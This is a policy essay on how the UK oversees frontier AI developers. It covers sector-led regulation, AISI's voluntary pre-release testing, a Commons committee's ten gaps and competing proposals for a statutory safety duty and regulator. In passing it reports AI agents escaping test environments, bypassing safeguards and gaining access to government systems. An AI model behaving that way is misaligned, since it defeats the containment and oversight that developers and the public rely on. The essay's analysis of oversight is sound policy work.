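# Frontier AI developers outside any UK regulator's remit

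## How Britain divides responsibility for overseeing AI

Britain has no general statute on artificial intelligence. Existing regulators for areas such as medicines, banking and personal data oversee AI in those areas under the laws they already enforce. This is usually called sector-led regulation, and in practice most of the duties fall on organisations that use AI. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, are harder to fit into this arrangement because their models can do many kinds of task and have no single declared use. Oversight of such a model therefore does not fall to any one regulator. Ministers and their critics disagree about how much this matters, partly because they use the same words to make different claims.

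### From the developer to the person affected

Suppose a company in California trains a general-purpose model, and a bank in Leeds pays to use it to answer questions from customers who have fallen behind on a loan. The company is the developer, which trains the model and decides whether and how to release it. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own product, service or work. A customer who asks the model how long she can defer a payment may get a wrong answer.

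In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the government's response to a consultation on its AI policy, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted anyone who designs, trains, adapts or combines models as a developer. This would include a small software firm that tunes another company's model for banks. The department separately identified "developers of highly capable general-purpose systems", the few organisations that spend heavily to build the most capable models. The argument about regulators' reach concerns this second group.

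The developer knows the most about the model but the least about the customer. It knows, or can find out, what went into the training, how the model behaved in tests and what it will do with its safeguards off. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can also watch for patterns of use across all the businesses that pay for access. It can retrain the model, tighten the safeguards, restrict who gets access or keep the model off the market. The bank can do none of this to the underlying model. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, by the Substack writer oliritchie, lists much the same measures when arguing for rules on developers: better safeguards, limits on access and, at the extreme, a bar on building some models.

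The bank has the customer's records, knows its own lending rules and reads the complaints. It can rewrite the instructions it gives the model, limit the model to certain questions, put a member of staff between the model and the customer, change supplier or switch the service off. But it cannot inspect how the model was trained, and unless the developer shares its test results, the bank has to judge the model by trying it out. The customer can dispute the answer she sees on screen and complain, though she may not know that a model wrote it.

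It makes sense to hold the bank responsible for a wrong answer about a loan, because it chose how to use the model, can check the answers, and already has a financial regulator. But if a criminal uses the same model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital is responsible only for its own defences, and there is no deployer between the criminal and the model. The developer, and anyone it allowed to test the model before release, had the best chance of foreseeing that the model could do this.

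Sometimes the developer is also the deployer. Developers offer chatbots directly to the public and run new models internally before anyone else has access to them. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak controls on this internal use among ten gaps in Britain's framework. The committee had in mind recent incidents, including some in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke out of test environments.

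Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it, and a deployer can alter it and may remove its safeguards. The committee observed that Chinese developers increasingly release models this way, and that firms with headquarters in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, open and closed. It described those firms as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". That slightly overstates the law, because a foreign company can owe legal duties for some of what it does in Britain, even if they are harder to enforce.

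### Regulating the use of AI and not the technology

In March 2023 the Conservative government of the day published a white paper, *AI regulation: a pro-innovation approach*, which put the weight of regulation at the bank's end of the chain. Existing regulators would govern AI where people use it. The white paper gave them five principles to interpret, each in its own field:

- safety, security and robustness;
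- appropriate transparency and explainability;
- fairness;
- accountability and governance;
- contestability and redress.

Britain left AI oversight to sector regulators mainly because the risk depends on context. The same model can suggest a recipe and summarise a patient's notes, and a rule strict enough for the notes would be needlessly strict for the recipe. In its 2024 response, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said it wanted to avoid "unnecessary blanket rules" that don't account for how people use a technology. It also thought regulators who knew their own sectors were better placed to judge such risks. Ministers accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, but argued that legislating before the risks were properly understood would deprive Britain of some of the benefits and make it slower to adapt to new risks.

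The white paper's principles have no statutory force. An organisation that treats people unfairly may well break equality or consumer law, but falling short of the fairness principle is not in itself unlawful. Many respondents to the consultation saw advantages in giving regulators a statutory duty regarding the principles. The government preferred to stay flexible and said it would keep the matter under review.

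This choice has a limited effect on developers, because a duty of that kind would have bound only the regulators, and only in fields where they already had powers. A safety principle can guide how a regulator uses its existing powers, but it cannot extend them to a company that the regulator's statute does not cover.

In February 2024 the government announced that it had asked 14 bodies, including the nuclear and exams regulators, to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. It offered £10 million to build up regulators' expertise and promised to look for gaps in their powers and remits. In the same document it conceded that highly capable general-purpose systems pose particular problems for a context-based approach. The approach has nonetheless survived a change of government. In September 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026),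 the framework still rested on existing laws and regulators, though a government spokesperson cautioned against assuming that it would always be enough.

### The regulators, their forum and the AI Security Institute

Five regulators matter most for AI developers. The data protection regulator, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), polices how organisations handle personal information. Ofcom regulates communications, which now includes the safety duties of many online services. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) acts against anti-competitive conduct and unfair treatment of consumers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises the conduct of banks, insurers and other financial firms. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees medicines and medical devices, which include some software.

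Ofcom, the CMA, the FCA and the ICO coordinate their work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which has no separate set of laws to enforce. The MHRA is not one of its four members, so the forum includes only some of the regulators relevant here.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests developers' models with their agreement and is not a regulator. AISI says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it also develops and tests ways to reduce them. A ministerial statement published by UK Parliament said it focuses on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, to mount cyber-attacks or to commit fraud and child sexual abuse. These are largely the harms that can occur without involving a regulated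 deployer. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said AISI had over a hundred technical experts.

### Who holds AI policy since July 2026

Much of the literature on British AI policy refers to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak created in 2023 and Andy Burnham abolished when he became prime minister in July 2026. AI policy now sits with the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and the cabinet. According to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector, and AISI. A new AI Taskforce, inside a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, is to lead the overall strategy.

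Of DSIT's other responsibilities, online safety moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and science and innovation moved to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, attends cabinet and works across the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, written for BCS, the professional body for computing.

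Dunlop, of the Institute for Government think tank, called the break-up of DSIT a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. She argued that DSIT had the advantage of being able to consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's wider digital strategy, and that three departments with broader briefs will find it harder to coordinate. Her argument has some force for AI developers, because a chatbot can raise questions of online safety and frontier risk at once, and those questions now belong to different departments. Parliamentary scrutiny is also oddly arranged, since the select committee that reported on frontier AI in November exists to examine the business department, which is responsible for neither AI strategy nor AISI.

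### Three claims about developers

The reorganisation moved civil servants and budgets but did not change the regulators' legal powers, which come from statute. A regulator's remit is the set of persons and activities over which a statute gives it functions and powers. The bank in Leeds is within the FCA's remit because of the business it does, while the developer that supplied the model is, for most purposes, outside it. Data protection law applies to the handling of personal data, so the same developer can fall within the ICO's remit when it trains a model on such data and outside it when the concern is that the model helps people write malicious software.

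So when someone says that frontier developers are outside any regulator's remit, it is worth asking which of three things they mean.

UK regulators can have some power over frontier AI developers. A developer that handles personal data, competes in a market or sells to consumers can come under data protection, competition or consumer law, wherever it sits in the supply chain. In 2023, for example, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the market for foundation models, the large models that other products build on. Critics who say developers are outside any regulator's remit are therefore wrong if they mean that no regulator has any power over them.

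The claim that frontier AI developers fall outside any UK regulator's remit may mean that no regulator has a general safety duty to enforce against them. A regulator or court could act on a breach of such a duty, which would cover the dangers of the model as a whole, whoever ends up using it. Rules on data, competition and consumer contracts each cover part of what a developer does, but nobody designed them to add up to a general safety duty. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a similar claim in November 2026, when it said that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

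Or they may mean that nobody can require a developer to have a model tested before release. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee AISI access to new models before release, or any action when AISI and the developer disagree about whether a model is safe. oliritchie complains more bluntly that AISI can advise a developer to reduce a risk but cannot compel it to.

Parliament could create either the safety duty or the testing power without the other. It could give AISI a right to test every new model but leave developers free to ignore the results. It could also impose a safety duty that courts apply only after something has gone wrong, without requiring any test beforehand. The committee rightly treats statutory access to models and the power to restrict or halt deployment as separate gaps, since closing one would not close the other.

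The current dispute is mainly about the safety duty and the testing power. Narayan promised in October 2026 to "legislate wherever necessary", which leaves open whether a law is needed yet and what it should require.

On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece hostile to the change, the new clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and to require developers to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. If an energy company relies on a model, for example, the model's developer could come into scope as a critical supplier, meaning one whose failure would put an essential service at risk. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes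 a more modest aim, which is to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. The two accounts are compatible, since a broad clause may have little effect until ministers write the detailed rules under it. Even on Smith's reading, the power belongs to a cyber security law and reaches developers through the services that depend on them, so it falls short of a right to test every frontier model for every serious danger. A month after the amendment appeared, the committee still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among its ten gaps.

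## The case that developers escape, and what critics would do about it

Much of the case against relying on voluntary arrangements for frontier AI appears in the February 2024 consultation response, in which ministers also defended sector-led regulation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology conceded that rules tied to context are hard to apply to highly capable general-purpose systems. It set out a case for binding requirements on the few organisations that develop such systems, to make them accountable for ensuring that the systems are safe enough. Existing regulators would still set rules for the use of AI in their own fields. The FCA would therefore remain responsible for how the bank in Leeds uses its chatbot with borrowers, while the Californian developer would be accountable to some authority for the model itself.

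The admission was qualified, since Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, placed the binding requirements "in the future", and her department said it would legislate only when confident that it was the right thing to do. Donelan also pointed out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the British approach, but this was easy for them because it put no new binding duties on them.

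*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), quotes the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, who warned in 2023 that the white paper would mean "a complete failure to regulate AI development where there is no regulator". That October Rishi Sunak complained that the only people testing frontier models were the people building them, and said the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". In the same speech he said he would not rush to regulate. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the promise in vaguer terms, but no bill followed. Both main parties have therefore accepted for more than two years that these developers will need legal duties,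 and the argument since has mostly been about when the duties should begin, what they should be and to whom they should be owed.

### The argument in four steps

Critics put the case in different ways, but most versions come down to this:

1. Only the company that makes a model can prevent some of the serious harms the model may cause.
2. Sector regulators enforce duties on particular uses of AI, so those duties fall on the organisations that use it.
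3. No other British law obliges the developer to prevent those harms.
4. So nobody has a legal obligation to prevent them.

Critics tend to skip the step about other laws, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

The claim about what only a developer can do is true of some harms and exaggerated for others. Ritchie and colleagues argue from developers' greater knowledge and control, the same advantages the Californian developer has over the bank in Leeds. For instance, a developer can teach a model to refuse to help criminals break into hospital computers, which protects every hospital at once, whereas each hospital can protect only itself.

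But the same chapter contains a good counterexample in AI tools for designing biological molecules. Ritchie and colleagues doubt that measures aimed at the models will be enough, and suggest stricter controls on companies that make DNA to order, sequencing programmes to catch new pathogens early, and stockpiles of protective equipment. The developer is therefore one of several parties who could help against an engineered virus, so "best placed" would be more accurate than "only". Being best placed is still a respectable reason for imposing a duty, and the law often puts duties on whoever can prevent a harm most easily, even when others could also help.

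"Only" is most accurate when the danger arises inside the company. AISI wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026 that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. It believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read these passages out at a parliamentary hearing the next day, and Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). If a model went badly wrong while its developer was still using it privately, there would be no bank or hospital using it that could notice the problem, and no deployer for a sector regulator to question.

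Ritchie and colleagues add a more speculative reason to regulate developers directly. Most businesses cannot afford to build a frontier model, so many products may come to depend on the same few, and a flaw in one model could then appear in every product built on it at once. Governments supervise the largest banks directly for a similar reason. A financial regulator investigating a lender's chatbot has no particular reason to check whether a hospital's booking system has the same fault, and might lack the power to do so.

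Sector duties do broadly fall on users, and critics often conflate two complaints about this. The first is that the wrong party is responsible. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, objects that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, which are often smaller and less able to identify a risk or prevent the harm. Its examples include software that flags workers for discipline without good reason and profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people. The employer or the prison service usually does have a legal obligation in such cases, but the committee thinks it sits with the wrong party, or with too few of the right ones. The second complaint is that the hacker and the runaway internal model leave no deployer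 to hold responsible. A remedy for one complaint may do little for the other. For example, fairer contracts between developers and deployers would help the employer but would have no effect on a criminal who signs up for a chatbot.

The step about other laws is the weakest as critics usually state it, because data protection, consumer and competition law already bind developers in some of what they do. Critics can still correctly claim that developers owe no general safety duty and that nobody can require them to have a model tested before release, and this narrower claim is enough for their purposes.

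### Whether to regulate the technology or its uses

Most safety regimes regulate both a technology and its use, according to Ritchie and colleagues. They are answering the common argument that governments should regulate only what people do with AI. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, a doctor must prescribe it properly, and the patient may not sell it on. Aircraft makers, airlines and pilots also have separate duties. On this view, a duty on developers would supplement sector-led regulation, much as the department suggested in 2024.

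The comparison shows that a product and its use can both be regulated, but it is less helpful on how to write the rules. A medicines regulator knows what a drug is for and can weigh its side effects against that purpose. A general-purpose model has no declared purpose, so a regulator asked whether it is safe enough has to make two decisions that none of the analogies settles: which misuses count, and how much extra danger is tolerable in exchange for everything else the model does.

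Ritchie and colleagues take more seriously the economic objection that burdening the companies that make AI looks perverse if AI matters so much for growth. They answer that competition will probably leave most of the economic value with the people who use AI, so Britain should care more about wide adoption than about low barriers to building frontier models. The argument is plausible for a country that builds few of these models, but it holds only if the rules do not keep them out of Britain, a risk the chapter acknowledges.

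### From forecasts to incidents

The chapter, which GovAI released in July 2025, had fairly thin evidence of danger. Studies suggested that models at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in 2023, gave untrained people slight help with a biological attack and gave experts none. OpenAI rated its newer o1 and o3 models as a "medium" risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The argument for a new regulator therefore relied heavily on how the technology was expected to develop.

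Later critics had more evidence, and the danger has become harder to describe as hypothetical. By November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee could cite AI agents that had gained access to government systems and bypassed safeguards, as well as the escapes from test environments. It also cited the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, on rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. Burnham told the hearing on 30 November that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript that Byrne published. Some of that rise could come from victims getting better at recognising and reporting such attacks, and the figure does not show which attacks a developer could have prevented.

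The critics' complaint also changed. In 2025 the GovAI chapter treated AISI as a success to build on. A year later the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies data and AI, argued that this success had exposed a fault in the system. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the institute credited AISI with world-class technical capacity but found it dependent on companies' cooperation and disconnected from regulatory action. AISI's testers could discover a danger that no regulator was in a position to act on. Better science would not fix this by itself, because developers would still be free to ignore more accurate warnings.

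### The ten gaps in the committee's report

The fullest list of what is missing comes from *Guardrails for growth*, the first in a planned series of reports by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The committee began hearing evidence on 13 October 2026 from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind responded the same day, followed by AISI and senior officials. The committee agreed its report four weeks later. The report also drew on other hearings, but such a short inquiry can identify powers the state lacks more easily than it can measure how much harm each missing power has caused.

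The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found these ten gaps in Britain's framework:

1. There is no definition of acceptable harm or of the thresholds at which a risk becomes too great.
2. Public bodies have no statutory power to obtain access to models.
3. Nobody independent verifies developers' safety claims.
4. Controls are too weak on training, on containment and on use inside the company before release.
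5. Developers need not produce evidence of safety before release.
6. Developers have no duty to report incidents.
7. Public bodies have no power to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. People who suffer harm have inadequate ways to establish liability and obtain redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Five of these most directly affect whether a public body could find a danger in time and act on it: access, verification, internal use, incident reports and the power to stop.

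Access to a model is a matter of degree. Someone who can only type questions into the finished product sees the model with its safeguards working. To learn what the model could do for an attacker who got round the safeguards, a tester may need a version without them. Testers may also want to read the model's written reasoning or ask the developer's engineers why it behaved oddly, and they will find more in a month than in a week. At present, all of this is negotiable. The details of any law would matter a great deal, because one that merely granted "access" could leave a company free to hand over a restricted version two days before launch. Compulsion would deal with outright refusal, but it would do less about a company that complied slowly and volunteered nothing.

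Independent verification means checking what developers say about themselves. A developer might say that its safeguards block nearly all attempts to misuse a model, but that figure means little unless someone knows which attempts the company tried and how hard it tried. Testing the model can check only some of these claims. AISI could establish that a model knows a lot about viruses, for example, without learning whether the developer monitors suspicious customers as it claims to. An independent verifier therefore needs to see the developer's procedures and records as well as the model.

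Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A company can have good reasons for this, since a full account of its security might help an attacker. But when the company being evaluated chooses what to redact, readers cannot tell whether a redaction is necessary or just convenient for the company. A public verifier with a right to the full text could check the redactions without disclosing what they cover.

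Internal use is the gap that pre-release testing is most likely to miss. A model that works on its developer's own research may have access to valuable code and large amounts of computing power. The committee grouped internal use with training and with containment, which means keeping a model inside the computer systems its developer intends. Effective rules might require a developer to tell a regulator when it starts using a much stronger model internally, limit what that model can access, and show that the containment works.

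Such rules would be the hardest for Britain to enforce, because most of the relevant computers and staff are abroad. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, is the obvious exception. Britain would probably have to regulate the others indirectly, for instance by requiring developers to show how they had used and contained a model internally before allowing them to sell it in Britain. That would give developers a reason to keep good records, but a regulator would still learn about failures only after they happened, and would learn nothing about models the developers never sold.

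Mandatory incident reports would help with failures that are rare at any one company. Frontier developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so an escape from one firm's test environment may be a useful warning to the rest. Under voluntary arrangements, a firm that has had an embarrassing failure decides whether anyone else hears of it. The hard part of a reporting duty is defining an incident. A definition limited to incidents that caused damage would exclude the near misses from which regulators could learn most, but one that included everything unexpected an agent did would produce more reports than they could handle. A workable rule would also have to set a deadline and specify who may see the reports, because companies will write more frankly if competitors and journalists cannot read them in full.

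The power to restrict or halt deployment would give the other measures practical effect. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, a regulator could stop short of a full halt and order the developer to remove one function or limit access to customers it has vetted. For an open-weight model, an order issued after release comes too late.

The law would also have to say how much evidence a regulator needs. Waiting for proof of harm defeats the purpose, while acting on a hunch could cut off thousands of businesses from a tool they rely on because of a harm that never occurs. Critics seldom dwell on the limited reach of a British order, which could stop a developer from serving customers in Britain but would not prevent a criminal in another country from using the same model against a British hospital. For harms like this, a national power to stop works mainly by giving the developer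 a commercial reason to fix the model everywhere.

### What each proposal would require

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thought no single measure would be enough and described five approaches that may all be necessary: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm addresses the four-step argument most directly, because it would create the obligation that critics say is missing.

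The campaign group ControlAI wants to make AISI the regulator. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, prefers a narrow bill that leaves AISI without regulatory powers. In September 2026 peers sought emergency powers to shut AI systems down.

| Proposal | Who is covered | What developers must do | Who enforces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | AI developers | Prevent harm, and submit to the powers missing from the ten gaps | A separate regulator, with AISI as adviser | How strict the duty should be |
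| Ada Lovelace Institute | AI developers | Give access for testing and meet conditions for release | A dedicated regulator | How early access should begin |
| Ritchie and colleagues | Developers of models above a computing threshold | Meet broad principles on safety, security and transparency | An independent regulator, informed by AISI | What counts as an intolerable risk |
| ControlAI | Developers of the most powerful systems | Obey binding rules | AISI | Whether companies would still help AISI beyond what the law demands |
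| Tony Blair Institute | Frontier developers | Meet a narrow set of duties | Not AISI, which would remain a technical body | Dangers outside the narrow set |

How severe a general duty to prevent harm would be depends on wording that Parliament has yet to write. No developer can guarantee that a model used by millions of people will never contribute to a crime. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 addresses a similar problem by requiring employers to protect their staff "so far as is reasonably practicable", and leaves the details to regulations, guidance and the courts. A similar formula for AI would make developers responsible for taking reasonable precautions, but not for every misuse. However, they would not know exactly what the law required until a regulator or a court had decided some cases.

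Ritchie and colleagues accept some of the same uncertainty. They want rules that state what a company must achieve but let it choose the method, because a detailed list of tests would soon be out of date. A developer would have to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, protect its models from theft, and give relevant information to regulators, users and the businesses that build on its models. Much of this resembles what leading developers promised at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, when they agreed to adopt frameworks for keeping the risks of their models tolerable. Unlike those promises, the rules would be enforceable. But the committee was right to put missing definitions first on its list, because a company that set its own generous threshold for "intolerable" risk could claim to comply.

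The GovAI proposal is the most specific about which developers the rules should cover. It would start with the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easier to measure than how dangerous the model is. One version would cover any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which GovAI said was more than any model released at that time had used. The European Union's AI Act initially set its threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk ten times lower, at 10^25. Another version would set the threshold at a tenth of the computation used in the largest training run, so it would rise as training runs grew. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the rules would apply from 5 × 10^25.

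A fixed threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to get more ability out of the same computation. A moving threshold would jump if one company trained a vastly larger model, and existing models could then drop out of scope without becoming any safer. Ritchie and colleagues expected to adjust the threshold and to add other measures, such as the number of users, the training data or particularly dangerous abilities. They also recognised that some newer models gain much of their performance from computation done while answering a question, which a training threshold does not count. With all these additions, the simple rule becomes a judgement about capability. That may be unavoidable, and it means the regulator will need people who can test models, or access to another organisation's testers.

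Of these proposals, the Ada Lovelace Institute's comes closest to a licence. The regulator it proposes could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene after identifying harm, according to MLex. Setting conditions would give the regulator options between approving a model and banning it, such as allowing release to vetted security researchers first or requiring better monitoring of customers. These powers centre on release, though, so their effect on internal use would depend on whether the regulator could demand access months earlier.

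The Joint Committee on Human Rights started from ordinary harms and proposed wider coverage. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counted 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for both developers and deployers and a ban on systems that infer people's emotions. Developers and deployers would have to look for risks to people's rights and deal with them before anyone is hurt. This would help a worker whom a faulty system flags for discipline. But a duty aimed at discrimination and privacy would not automatically cover cyber-attacks or loss of control, and it could fall on many small developers whose models are nowhere near the frontier. Anyone who wants a single AI bill to satisfy both parliamentary committees will have to decide how far small developers and frontier developers should have the same duties.

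The emergency powers that peers sought cover a much shorter period than the other proposals. A shutdown power applies to whoever is running the dangerous system when the emergency comes, and by itself requires nothing of them beforehand. It would be valuable if other precautions had failed and the system ran on equipment in Britain. But it gives nobody a right to inspect a model in normal times, so whoever held the power would have to learn of an emergency from a developer, an intelligence agency or a news report. It also cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. It makes sense as an addition to the other proposals but is a poor substitute for them.

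Breese (2026) reported in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* that pressure for some kind of legislation was growing by October, while the AI minister, Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

### Should the people who test models also enforce the rules?

The critics agree far more about the need for a regulator than about AISI's place in it. ControlAI would give AISI regulatory powers, which has a clear practical advantage because AISI already has the technical staff, secure facilities and working relationships. Few people in Britain can do this work, so a new regulator would have to recruit from the same small pool, possibly from AISI itself, and might spend its first years understanding the models less well than the companies it supervised. Giving AISI the powers would also let the people who found a danger issue orders themselves, removing the handover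 where the Ada Lovelace Institute says warnings get lost.

Other British regulators both assess evidence and act on it. The MHRA assesses the evidence on a medicine and can take it off the market, and this arrangement is widely accepted.

The main argument against giving AISI regulatory powers is that companies talk more freely to a scientific partner than to an enforcer. Ritchie and colleagues report this objection, citing Mökander and others, who worry that such powers would make it harder for AISI to work with companies on the science of AI safety. A developer that now lets AISI try an unfinished model, or explains a failure it does not yet understand, might deal with AISI through lawyers if the same official could later fine it. Aviation offers some support for this argument. Britain keeps the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which works out why aircraft crash, separate from the Civil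 Aviation Authority, which regulates airlines, partly so that people will be frank with the investigators.

Some evidence suggests that developers value the present relationship. Ritchie and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said he would once have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong" and was impressed by how quickly the British one ran its tests. His remarks show that a company liked working with a tester that had no power over it, but not that the company would stop cooperating with a regulator. Companies also have an interest in saying that gentle arrangements work best. The fear that regulation would make developers less cooperative is reasonable, but it is still a prediction.

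GovAI also warns that if the Trump administration treated foreign rules on American models as overreach, an AISI with enforcement powers could lose goodwill with the US government as well as with AI companies in San Francisco. It therefore suggests keeping AISI as a separate source of expertise within government, rather like the National Cyber Security Centre, and letting an independent regulator use its advice.

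Separating AISI from the regulator has a drawback that supporters tend to understate. Suppose AISI finds that a model can help an amateur attack a power station. If it must tell the regulator, the developer has almost as much reason to be guarded as if AISI were the regulator. If AISI may keep the finding to itself, the developer can be candid, but the country again has a tester whose findings lead to no action. Parliament would therefore have to decide which findings AISI must pass on, perhaps those that cross a published threshold of danger, and which it could treat as shared research.

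Compulsory access would also weaken the case for keeping AISI friendly with developers, much of which assumes that companies can refuse to provide their models. If a regulator could order a developer to provide a model and then ask AISI to test it, AISI would no longer depend on goodwill for the basic tests. It would still want goodwill for things that a statute cannot easily require, including early conversations, engineers' time and joint experiments. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee seems to want both, since it listed the lack of statutory access as a gap and also called for voluntary cooperation to be protected and strengthened.

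The case for a separate enforcer looks somewhat stronger, provided that serious findings go to it automatically. AISI's scientific work would be hard to rebuild if companies became defensive, and decisions to halt a product involve legal procedure, economic judgement and appeals, which AISI did not hire its researchers to handle. But this advantage could disappear if a new body took several years to set up, because AISI with clear regulatory powers would do more about the gap than an ideal regulator that had only been proposed. Parliament could also start with AISI and separate the functions later, though some of the damage to trust might have happened by then.

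Burnham's own proposals leave this choice open. At the hearing on 30 November he set out four principles: that humans keep control of AI and can intervene when it goes wrong, that developers are open about risks and report incidents rapidly, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI serves good ends. He suggested that these experts might work inside the companies. Byrne told him that the principles echoed much of the committee's report, which they clearly do on incident reporting and verification. But Burnham presented them as the start of a conversation about global guardrails ahead of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. An expert working inside a company might be the first outsider to see that a model was dangerous, but it is unclear from the principles whom that expert would alert, or what that person could order the company to do.

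## The government's case for existing law and voluntary cooperation

Ministers accept much of what critics say about frontier AI. Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of what they build. But ministers doubt that a British statute would make the country safer than the present arrangements. They think that regulators who know a sector judge its risks best, that a statute would soon be out of date, that AISI gets more from companies by cooperating with them, and that Britain can do little alone about developers based abroad.

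### What a statute might put at risk

Narayan gave the fullest version of the case on 8 July 2026, in evidence to Byrne's committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether it was satisfactory that AISI could not force companies to hand over models before release. Narayan replied that the outcome mattered more than the mechanism. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had a statutory right to see models before release. He said Britain was nevertheless the only country outside the United States whose government could test the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI in advance, and that it had tested all the main recent ones. He credited "state capacity", meaning the expertise the government had built up while working with the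 companies. He argued that anyone who wanted to switch to another mechanism should show that it would do as well.

This is a better argument than a general complaint about red tape, because those making it accept the critics' aim of independent testing before a model's public release. Baroness Lloyd, then a technology minister, had made a similar argument in a Lords debate in January (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). She said that close collaboration had let AISI test more than 30 models, that companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards, and that ministers thought this was "the best way to proceed".

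The comparison with other countries shows that a government can get early access without a law. It can't show that a law would end that access, because Narayan himself says nobody outside the United States has tried one. He also told the committee that Britain's ability to evaluate models was "very tenuous". A law that companies disliked might end such an arrangement, but so might a change of policy at one of the companies.

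In his October statement, Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with AI companies and the US government to "retain" AISI's pre-release access to models. He confirmed that AISI was now testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Access had evidently been uncertain enough to need ministers' attention, and the US government had some influence over it. Ministers take this as a reason to be careful with the companies and the Americans, but it is also a reason to worry about depending on them.

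The claim about sector regulators is easier to defend, but it covers less of the problem. If the bank in Leeds uses a chatbot that presses a borrower into payments she can't afford, the FCA already knows how a bank should treat someone in arrears fairly. A new AI regulator would have to learn this, probably from the FCA, and might meanwhile give the bank conflicting instructions. Lloyd could also point to regulators' existing work, such as the ICO's guidance on AI and data protection and an FCA review of how AI might change financial services. But she said only that existing regulators oversee "most" AI systems at the point of use.

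In practice, the government has one policy for the bank's chatbot and another for frontier models. When an MP asked in May 2026 how ministers were ensuring that AI was developed responsibly, Narayan listed AISI's expertise, a growing industry of firms that check AI systems, and robust regulation at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief, a parliamentary monitoring service. Knowledge of a sector is a good reason to regulate at the point of use. Ministers rely mainly on AISI and the victims' own defences to counter criminals who misuse a model directly.

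Ministers can also point to how quickly the technology is changing. Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a ministerial statement to Parliament on 7 September, cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were ahead of that trend. If the trend held and a bill took fifteen months to get from consultation to royal assent, models would by then be completing tasks eight times as long as they could at the start. A statute that named particular tests or capabilities could be obsolete before it came into force.

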